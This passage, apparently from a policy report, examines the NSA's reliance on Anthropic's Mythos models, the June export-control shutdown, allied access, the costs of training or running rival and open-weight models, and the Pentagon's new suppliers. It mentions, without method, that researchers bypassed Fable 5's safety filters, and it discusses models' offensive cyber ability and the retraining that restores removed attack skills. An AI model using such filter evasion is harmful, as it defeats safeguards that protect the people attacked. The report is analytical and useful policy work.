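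Open-weight models took longer to complete the attack. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July, finished it once in ten attempts, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. It completed 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. On a separate set of 41 tasks, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models usually lag by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI warned that open-weight developers might not match the recent jumps in capability by Mythos and GPT-5.5 as quickly.

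A 23-day lead is far too short to be a lasting technical advantage, but it can matter more in this work than in most. An analyst benefits from a slightly better tool for summarising reports only while using it, whereas a flaw that an agency finds during those 23 days remains useful after rivals catch up, until somebody fixes it.

### Chips, a contract and six engineers

OpenAI progressed quickly, but GPT-5.5 did not reach the NSA's networks. In May, The New York Times reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had personally approved the NSA's continued use of Anthropic's technology because of a chip shortage. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, which summarised the story, the intelligence agencies had too few of Nvidia's new Grace Blackwell chips to run current models from OpenAI and others. Mythos also ran on older chips, which supposedly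 made it the only quick solution for the NSA's classified networks. The Next Web likewise wrote that the agency had no alternative.

Money could not fix this quickly. The White House approved $9 billion for new chips, but Congress still had to agree. According to the Times story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), even then Amazon and the other cloud companies would need a long time to build classified data centres, which are physically separate from ordinary ones and follow stricter security rules. OpenAI also had no contract to supply the NSA, because its agreement with the Pentagon did not cover the agency.

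The chip shortage cannot have ruled out every rival model, because the Pentagon moved Maven to other companies' models within months. Perhaps it ruled out only the largest ones, or left too few machines for the NSA's share of the work. Officials also had a reason to stress the shortage, because blaming it for their use of a blacklisted supplier was less embarrassing than admitting that the blacklist had been a mistake.

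In early June, the Financial Times reported, citing anonymous sources, that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. They were showing NSA staff how to use Mythos and building custom applications for them, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026). Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's story, noted that nobody had confirmed whether the agency used the model to attack foreign systems.

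Those applications would have made Mythos harder to replace, because the NSA would have had to adapt or rebuild them even if OpenAI had delivered an equally good model that month. The report is also awkward for the Pentagon's legal case, because Michael had named Anthropic's engineers as part of the danger and an agency of his own department had apparently invited them in.

### Did Mythos break into classified systems?

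Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Rudd has not confirmed it publicly.

A US official, speaking anonymously, gave the Associated Press a more modest account. KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, which carried the AP story, reports the official as saying that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run a test together. According to the official, Mythos had found certain weaknesses within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The Economist's defence editor, Shashank Joshi, who had helped to spread Warner's remark, wrote that it would be a mistake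 to take it literally. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that he thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions.

The anonymous official's version is easier to believe because Warner was repeating a conversation, and finding a weakness is a much smaller achievement than breaking in. Finding weaknesses is still enough to explain why the NSA would value the model, since an agency that protects secret networks wants to learn about them before anyone else does. But neither account includes a comparison with another model or with a good human team given more time, either of which might have found the same weaknesses.

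### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has filters that detect risky requests, including many about hacking, and pass them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 is the same model with some of those safeguards removed, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations.

Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. The Philadelphia Inquirer pointed out in August that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom had helped to invent Mythos. The company could not reliably check its users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to the law firm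 Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known case of the US government using export controls against a particular AI model.

Researchers at Amazon had reported a way to get around Fable 5's filters, which worried the government. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the bypass had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, and that the ability shown in the report was "widely available from other models", including GPT-5.5. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, Anthropic later tested this, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration.

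Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down its product's abilities that week, and it had gained attention in April by predicting a long lead. The two statements are compatible, though, because in April the company was describing everything Mythos could do, and in June only what one bypass of Fable 5 had revealed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed the research and also found "no unique capabilities" that justified such a reaction. More than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They had a reason to call the models harmless, since they wanted them back, but many also said they regularly used other models for the same work. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thought any bypass that gave access to a cyber weapon was plainly serious.

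NSA employees are US citizens, so the order was not aimed at them, but the shutdown affected them. Two anonymous people told Defense One that parts of the agency had lost Mythos 5 (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). One said some analysts had received a notice, and the other said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older agreements. An official quoted second-hand by Joshi said the teams testing the government's own networks had lost their authority to use the model, because it came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for vetted users.

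Since Anthropic cannot switch off an installed copy, the NSA was probably using Mythos 5 through hosted access, or else stopped because its permission had ended. The earlier versions may have been installed copies. If so, the agency kept the models it held itself and lost the newest one because somebody else was running it.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quoted his letter, and Anthropic confirmed the decision in a statement to Wingrove and Metz (*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). Neither report names the NSA among the institutions. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that it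 said blocked the reported bypass more than 99% of the time, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

The shutdown therefore lasted two weeks for the favoured institutions and about two and a half for everyone else. Unlike the Pentagon's phase-out of Claude, it was sudden. No report describes an NSA operation that failed because of it, though the agency would be unlikely to publicise one. The NSA could also have easily fallen back on Mythos Preview, if it still had it. Other customers could use Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover. Suddenly losing every Anthropic model would have been a much harder test.

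### What allied governments lost

Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence with the United States in an alliance called the Five Eyes. The shutdown surprised their governments, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. AISI lost access to models it was testing, TechSpot reported. The European Union's cybersecurity agency had reached an agreement with Anthropic to get Mythos 5 only in early June.

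Allies also waited longer than American institutions. Lutnick's letter of 26 June let Anthropic's approved American customers share Mythos 5 with their foreign employees, but it gave foreign governments no date for access. European officials told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* shows that AISI was testing Mythos 5 again by the summer.

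No allied government has published what it used in the meantime, but Opus 4.8 was available to all of them. Since the spring, OpenAI had also been signing up allied governments for versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions on security work, so some probably already had a close substitute. The German Marshall Fund, a policy institute, mentions reports that Chinese models could do most of what Fable 5 did, but a Western security agency would hesitate to use one on sensitive systems, even if it ran the model on its own computers.

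Switching to another American company would have given allies only limited protection. On the day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos 5, OpenAI, at the US government's request, released its new GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Sobhan (2026) reported both restrictions in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. An American agency that loses one supplier can turn to another, but if Washington restricts the newest models of every American developer, a foreign government has to use older models, open-weight ones or its own.

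The German Marshall Fund argues that the episode strengthened the case for European alternatives such as the French developer Mistral. It also notes that the French domestic intelligence service announced in June that it would replace Palantir with a French company, ChapsVision, and that its German counterpart had made a similar change. The agencies must have been considering such large changes well before 12 June, so their decisions are better evidence of an existing wish for independence than of the order's effects.

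### Why the NSA kept the model

When Axios revealed on 19 April that the NSA was using Mythos, no other model had matched it in AISI's tests, so its quality was a good enough reason to want it. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that officials who disliked Anthropic admitted its tools could help national security.

By late May, when news of Wiles's approval came out, that reason was weaker because GPT-5.5 had matched the first version of Mythos. The newer version was ahead again, though, and Nextgov reported that the NSA was using the latest one in June. The agency now also had reasons to stay with Anthropic that would apply even if a rival equaled Mythos. It lacked the chips to run OpenAI's current models and had no contract with the company.

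The government was also divided. Some defence officials still thought that Anthropic's refusal showed it was unreliable, while others in the administration wanted to end the dispute so that they could use its products. The White House was prepared to accept terms that the Pentagon had rejected. The contract it was completing in May reportedly barred the model from processing Americans' data and left out the phrase "any lawful use".

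This division explains how the NSA was allowed to keep Mythos better than it explains why the agency wanted to. If the NSA had already been running an equally good model, it would have had little reason to ask the White House for an exception. Even a united government might have granted one, because the Pentagon's own rules let units keep Claude for critical work when there was no viable alternative. The NSA could have made a strong case under those rules in April, and a reasonable one in May because of the chips.

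The June order looks more like the work of a divided government than of one protecting an irreplaceable tool. As a side effect of a rule about foreigners, one department took the newest Mythos away from the NSA, which belongs to another department, and then took two weeks to begin restoring it. The officials who wrote the order either did not know how much the NSA relied on the model or thought the agency could manage without it for a while.

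If Wiles had refused in May, the NSA would have lost far more time than the 23 days OpenAI took to catch up, because it would have had to sign a contract with OpenAI, find or wait for suitable chips, get the new model accredited and rebuild its custom applications. If it had already had an OpenAI contract and enough modern chips, it could have begun replacing Mythos on 30 April.

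## What it costs to build a competing model or run an open one

A government with no second supplier ready, as was the case at the NSA in May 2026, could try to train its own model, or download an open-weight model and run it on its own chips. Renting enough chips to run one copy of a large open-weight model costs a few hundred thousand dollars a year. Training a rival to Claude costs hundreds of times as much, and a rich country may find the money easier to get than anything else it needs.

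### The "no moat" memo of 2023

In a memo that leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer wrote, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI". The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model had leaked two months earlier, and hobbyists had started to adapt them using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This let one person teach the model new behaviour in an evening. The engineer wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion weights that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion, and concluded that customers would not pay for a restricted model if free ones were about as good.

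The $100 covered only the last step, in which the hobbyists adapted a model that Meta had already trained at its own expense. The forecast about customers also proved inaccurate, at least for the leading companies. Anthropic had hardly any revenue when the memo leaked, but was making $14 billion a year by February 2026.

The memo was more accurate about how long a lead lasts. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes Meta's Llama-2-70B, released two months after the leak, as the first open model to approach the frontier. Open-weight developers have continued to follow the frontier since. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026, the four highest-scoring models on Artificial Analysis's index were closed and the next four were open. Much of the traffic on OpenRouter has also moved to open-weight models.

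The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up". Once an open model can do a task, the price of that task drops sharply, but by then the best closed models can do something new that customers will pay for. The memo was roughly right about any fixed level of ability, because rivals reach it within months, so a government that needs a model as good as last spring's can get one from many sources. The memo was wrong about the frontier, where the leaders keep a short lead.

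### The price of one training run

Developers measure the size of a training run in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for every token of text. Apertus, a Swiss public model from 2025, has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations (6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion).

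A run of 10^26 operations is about 16 times larger. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 10^15 operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 4 × 10^14 useful operations is a reasonable assumption. The run then takes:

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour per chip, that comes to about $140 million. The table applies the same calculation to three real models. Its last column assumes 3,000 chips, about as many as the French company Mistral used to train Mistral Large 3 in 2025.

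| Training run | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost | Time on 3,000 chips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.3 million | $5 million | 1 month |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.4 million | $9 million | 2 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 26 million | $53 million | 1 year |
| A run of 10^26 | 10^26 | 69 million | $140 million | 2 years 8 months |

The estimates are a little low. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, and Meta reported 31 million for Llama 3.1 405B.

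Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had usually guessed too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) cites a clarification from Anthropic that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Mythos and Fable could have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the models. So $140 million is probably an upper limit for the kind of Claude model the Pentagon replaced, but it may be too low for the one the NSA wanted to keep.

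Developers can get by with so little because their methods keep improving. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, credited better algorithms with a large part of the recent gains, as reported in 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). The best-known outside estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put 179 models on one scale of ability, C, and related it to the number of training operations, F:

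C = k × ln(F) + b

k measures how much ability increases with extra computing, and b measures the quality of the methods. Comparing small and large models from the same family, such as Llama 2, gives an estimate of k because Meta trained these models with the same methods. The average estimate of k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The computing needed to reach a fixed ability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

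At that rate, a level of ability that costs $140 million today will cost about $23 million in a year and $4 million in two. But the estimate of k is based on three families of Llama models, and the results differed considerably between them. The yearly improvement could plausibly be anywhere from none to a factor of 50, so after one year the same ability could cost anywhere from $3 million to $140 million.

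A newcomer may also gain less than average. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods that help a lot in large runs and hardly at all in small ones. In its hypothetical example, one technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A state with a small cluster would gain little from such a technique even if it knew about it.

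Whoever builds a competing model might not know the best methods, because developers keep them secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's testers had found most informative, saying it was cutting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals would spend money or time to learn what it knows.

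### What the final run leaves out

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million but warned that this left out earlier research and experiments. Ho and colleagues also count only the final run. A developer first tries many ideas in smaller runs, and most of the ideas fail. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development, and that the final training runs of the models it released accounted for less than half of that $5 billion. A government could avoid some of the failures by copying published methods, but it would still have to find out which methods work together on its own machines.

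The later stages of training need more than chips. In the first stage, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then gives it problems to attempt and strengthens whatever led to good answers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were nearly identical at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The tests used different settings, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The scores still suggest that a government could pay for a very large pretraining run and end up with a worse model than a company that trained a smaller one well.

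Reinforcement learning needs thousands of problems with answers that a computer or an expert can check. For programming, a developer can use public code and its tests. For intelligence analysis, somebody with a clearance would have to write the problems and grade the answers. A government has an advantage because it owns the intelligence reports and employs the analysts, though it would have to take the analysts away from their normal work.

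Few researchers can run all this, and companies pay them far more than a civil-service salary. A government could hire a contractor instead, but the most experienced contractors are the same frontier developers it wanted to do without.

Finally, the developer needs chips to run the model for its users. The training cluster could do this once training ends, but then it would not be free to train the next version. If a government trains one model and stops, that model will become more outdated each year, like any installed copy that its developer no longer updates.

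### Why more money does not always help

Meta planned to spend up to $145 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, according to Fortune. In 2025 it had paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's founder in charge of its own AI work. Even so, its Muse Wonder model was six or seven months behind the best model in November 2026. The $145 billion was not all for Muse Wonder, since much of Meta's equipment selects posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Still, a lack of chips or money is unlikely to explain why Meta was behind.

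xAI, which Elon Musk announced in July 2023, is a better example of what money can do. Two years later, its Grok 4 had the same estimated ability as OpenAI's o3, 2.51 units on the scale that Ho and colleagues built. GPT-5 came out the following month with 2.65, which put xAI three months behind at the usual pace of 0.55 units a year. A new company had nearly caught up in two years, using billions of dollars, experienced researchers and one of the largest data centres in the world. The Pentagon took a little over seven months to replace Claude with existing models, so even a government that could build a model as fast as xAI would do much better to switch suppliers first.

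China has the researchers and the money but is short of chips, because American export controls keep the best ones out. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of the country's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye used satellite pictures of cooling equipment to estimate how much power the site can use, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips it holds. They estimated that it had about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, with the combined computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, within a range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times the Horinger site's computing capacity.

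Computing power equal to 81,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 36 days, if Huawei's chips can be kept as busy as Nvidia's. Colossus 2 would need less than three days. China's shortage therefore doesn't prevent its developers from doing a training run of this size, but it leaves them fewer chips for testing ideas between runs and for serving customers.

Chinese companies can't easily get enough computing power from domestic chipmakers. Huawei will produce about 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Some companies have instead rented chips abroad, with a capacity of about 1 million H100s in 2026, or 12 times that of the Inner Mongolian site, according to the Russian site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post. Others have smuggled chips in, and trade data mentioned in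 *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) suggest that $3 billion worth reached China this way through Malaysia.

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the US government and American developers moved in November 2026 to block the renting and the smuggling, and to stop the answers of American models from being used as a third source of help. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. This is still a forecast, because the Chinese models on sale in December finished training before the measures could have had much effect. The first real evidence will come from the models of 2027.

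### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model (the teacher), saves the answers, and trains its own model (the student) to give those answers. The developer needs only a customer account, not access to the teacher's weights, so developers of closed models forbid distillation in their terms and look for accounts that send questions in bulk.

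How much the student learns depends on what the answers contain. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters thought the students were about as good as ChatGPT, but more careful tests showed that they had picked up its confident, tidy style and had hardly improved at tasks that were rare in the training answers. The Google engineer had been impressed by models of this kind in the memo, and so probably overestimated how close the hobbyists were.

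A model learns more from worked solutions. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most of them step-by-step solutions by its much larger R1 model. The Qwen model then solved 72.6% of the problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest for secondary-school students. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, it solved 47%. For a small model, learning from a stronger model's solutions was both cheaper and more effective. Several American developers now hide their models' full reasoning from customers, partly to prevent this kind of copying.

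In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic wanted tighter export controls, and the accusation helped its case. Even if the numbers are right, nobody outside these companies knows how much the exchanges improved their models. If distillation (training on another model's outputs) explains most of their progress, they should quickly fall further behind once American developers close the accounts. If they stay only a few months behind, they were mostly doing their own work.

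Distillation is less useful to a government that is losing a supplier, because it requires access to the model being copied, and a sudden cut-off ends that access. A phase-out leaves time to save the old model's answers to real work and train an open-weight model on them, although a supplier's terms would probably forbid this, and there is no report that the Pentagon tried it. More modestly, the government could save a few thousand of the old model's answers, have analysts grade them, and use them to judge the replacement.

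### Open-weight models and how far behind they are

A developer can't take back a model's weights once it has published them. Every downloaded copy will still work even if the developer deletes its own copy, stops offering support or goes bankrupt. A government can therefore lose such a model only through its own decision or that of its courts and legislature. The developer still decides whether to publish the next version.

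This security means giving up some capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between a publicly available closed model first reaching a score and the release of an open-weight model with the same score. Most of the major open-weight models since 2024 were two to six months behind when they came out. On 3 December 2026 the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and the increase is the 29 days that had passed since then.

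The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date. A government that refuses to run Chinese models on its secret networks is therefore about three months further behind than one that accepts them. Its caution is reasonable, because tests could miss deliberate poisoning by the developer.

Other measurements give similar or longer lags.

- Epoch AI found an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index.
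- Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.
- *How far behind is open-source AI?* traces a peak of almost ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and a fall to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. Only 23 of the 324 open models it tracks were better than every open model before them.
- *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

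Public test results can mislead buyers because developers can tune their models to the tests, on purpose or by accident. This analysis suggests that open-weight developers have done so more than closed ones. Military work is more like a private test, since developers haven't seen the tasks in advance. An agency that expects, based on public tests, to fall three months behind by switching to Kimi may fall more than six months behind.

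The lag could also grow. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback. The developer of a downloaded model doesn't get that feedback, though a government running its own copy could collect it.

### What it costs to run one

Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights. If each takes one byte, the model fills 1,100 gigabytes of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least 14 chips, and 16 in practice because a standard server holds eight. At $2 an hour each, 16 chips cost $32 an hour, or about $280,000 a year. A training run of 10^26 operations costs as much as running one copy for 500 years.

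One copy can answer many people at once, but a large ministry would need several, and a force the size of the US military might need hundreds. A hundred copies would cost $28 million a year at the same rate. A secret network would cost more because it needs its own accredited machines, which are idle at night.

Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. An agency satisfied with today's quality should therefore soon need far fewer chips. One that always wants the newest open-weight model will save less, because the best models tend to be large.

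The Pentagon also has open-weight suppliers. Nvidia provides its Nemotron models, and the start-up Reflection AI has a similar agreement. Nvidia makes its money from chips, so it has good reason to give away models that people need chips to run. It also publishes much, but not all, of Nemotron's training data, according to *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). Customers can check that data for some problems they couldn't find by examining the weights alone.

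### A licence that nobody could enforce

Once a model's weights are public, its developer's objections do little to stop a military from using it. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military assistant called ChatBIT on an early version of Meta's Llama. They trained it further on about 100,000 military dialogues to help with intelligence and operational decisions. Meta's licence barred military use, and Meta said the researchers had broken its policy, but it had no practical way to make them stop. It also said that one outdated American model hardly mattered to a country investing so much in AI. A few days later Meta gave US defence agencies and their contractors permission to use Llama.

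Meta was probably right that one old model mattered little. ChatBIT was a research project, and no published evidence shows that Chinese units relied on it. The Chinese military also soon had a better domestic model, which supports Meta's view. In October 2025 Reuters found a dozen procurement notices from that year in which Chinese military bodies mentioned DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had also shown a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek. Procurement notices and company brochures are weak evidence of daily use, because they only describe what an army wants to buy or a seller hopes to sell.

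If Meta had kept Llama closed, the Academy's researchers would have had to wait perhaps a year until DeepSeek's models were good enough to use instead. Once a developer has released a model's weights, refusing to supply the current version takes almost nothing away from a government, because the government can run a copy.

A developer that cannot control its model after release can still weaken it beforehand. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That was still far above the 33% its predecessor had scored. General programming skill probably accounts for most of the score, and a developer can't remove that skill without ruining the product.

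The missing training material is a minor obstacle for a government that wants to use an open-weight model for cyber operations. A cyber agency could train the model on its own examples of attacks for a small fraction of the original training cost. Someone with worse intentions could do the same. Removing the material mainly stops people who download the model but lack either the skill or the data to change it.

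Legislatures can restrict open weights more effectively than developers can, at least for future models. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have kept American companies from publishing the weights of new models, but it could not have removed the copies already on computers abroad.

### Models that governments have built

The Swiss model, Apertus, is the most complete public example. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre trained it and published the weights, data and training code. By the earlier calculation, the final training run would have cost about $9 million on rented chips. It used about a sixteenth as much computation as a run of 10^26 operations. The developers used only data that they believed they could lawfully publish. Apertus was well behind the leading models when it was released.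 Its developers wanted a model that anyone could inspect and that handled many languages, including Romansh, and a state might reasonably prefer such a model for public services.

The United Arab Emirates was more ambitious. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government, released Falcon 180B, then among the best open-weight models. Training it took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Llama 3.1 405B, released within a year, took ten times as many. The institute kept publishing models but concentrated on smaller ones. Its experience shows that a small, rich state can get close to the open-weight frontier once, but that staying there is expensive.

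Singapore took a cheaper route with SEA-LION, a family of models for the languages of South-East Asia. Its developers trained the first versions from scratch, but later got better results for less money by adapting models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. SEA-LION now depends on foreign companies continuing to publish weights, but its developers don't need anyone's permission to run it.

In June 2024 the US Air Force's research laboratory opened NIPRGPT, a chat service for unclassified work that ran existing open-weight models on the military's own network. The Air Force closed it in December 2025, the month GenAI.mil opened with Google's Gemini. It gave up a working service that no developer could withdraw for a better commercial one, two months before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic came to a head. NIPRGPT would not have replaced Claude in Maven, because it handled no secret material.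 But the people who ran it knew how to keep an open-weight model running on a military network, and the Pentagon could have used that expertise in March 2026.

No government is known to have trained a frontier model. A secret project is possible, but it would need 30,000 or more chips and a power supply for them, which would be hard to hide from satellite analysts. Such analysts have already counted cooling towers in Inner Mongolia.

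### What three kinds of state could do

The United States could easily pay for a government model. A training run of $140 million is about 0.014% of a defence budget of $1 trillion, and even with ten times as much for experiments and staff, it would be a minor programme. The reason not to build one is that several American companies already sell better ones. A second contract would cost the Pentagon less than a laboratory and take effect much sooner. The Pentagon could also keep Ergo or Nemotron installed and accredited as a reserve. Even with a six-month lag, that would have spared staff the weeks of searching in Excel.

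France has to plan for a cut-off that it did not cause, such as the one Washington ordered in June. The French company Mistral has a framework agreement with the armed forces ministry, which has its own classified supercomputer for AI. To finish a training run of 10^26 operations in three months, Mistral would need about 32,000 H100 chips. At roughly $30,000 each, they would cost close to $1 billion, excluding buildings and power. France could afford that, though it would be a large item in a defence budget of about €57 billion. The chips would also come from an American company under American export rules, so Washington could block further sales, but it could not switch off chips already in France.

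Waiting a year would make the same project much cheaper. If the sixfold estimate holds, matching today's ability in late 2027 would take a little over 5,000 chips. France can thus stay close to the frontier for billions a year, or a year or more behind it for a small part of that. It may accept the longer lag for its most sensitive work, and it can buy American models for the rest while they are available. France could share the cost with Germany or other neighbours, but each partner would then have some say over the model, and a dispute could lead to another withdrawal.

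A small state without a supercomputer, such as Estonia, cannot realistically train a competitive model, but it could still run an open one. Two servers with 16 chips would hold Ergo or a model of similar size, at about $280,000 a year, and a small team could adapt it to Estonian. The best Chinese and American models it could run are about three months of progress apart. Hosted access to Claude or ChatGPT would give Estonia better answers with less work, but a company or a foreign government could end that access. For most small states, it is probably sensible to use the hosted model every day and keep the two servers running, using them for real tasks often enough that staff know what the weaker model gets wrong.

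## Which other developers took the work, and on what terms

Other American developers were willing to sell the Pentagon their models, so it did not have to train its own or fall back on an open-weight one. One developer had agreed before the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, and another agreed on the evening of the break.

### From one supplier to eight

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. xAI accepted that standard for classified work. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reports that a defence official confirmed the agreement on 23 February. That was four days before the break with Anthropic. The Pentagon was also pressing Google and OpenAI to agree, but one source said that OpenAI was "not close to getting a deal".

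OpenAI took over the work within the week. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) reported the agreement at 10:12 p.m. Washington time on 27 February, about five hours after Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic. OpenAI published part of the contract the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

Google followed in the last week of April. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes a Google spokesperson confirming that the company was supporting classified projects.

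On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies that would put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX is included because Musk had merged xAI into it. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon listed seven companies that morning and added Oracle later in the day, and Oracle (2026) published its own announcement. Oracle mainly rents out computing power, so the Pentagon had gained fewer than eight new substitutes for Claude.

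Grok and ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified chat site, on 31 August, the Pentagon's news service confirmed. OpenAI had announced ChatGPT's arrival on 9 February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), so the launch took nearly seven months even though both sides were eager. By then the model was no longer OpenAI's newest. Staff began with GPT-5.4 Terra and were to get GPT-5.6 Terra soon, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*.

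### What the contracts allow

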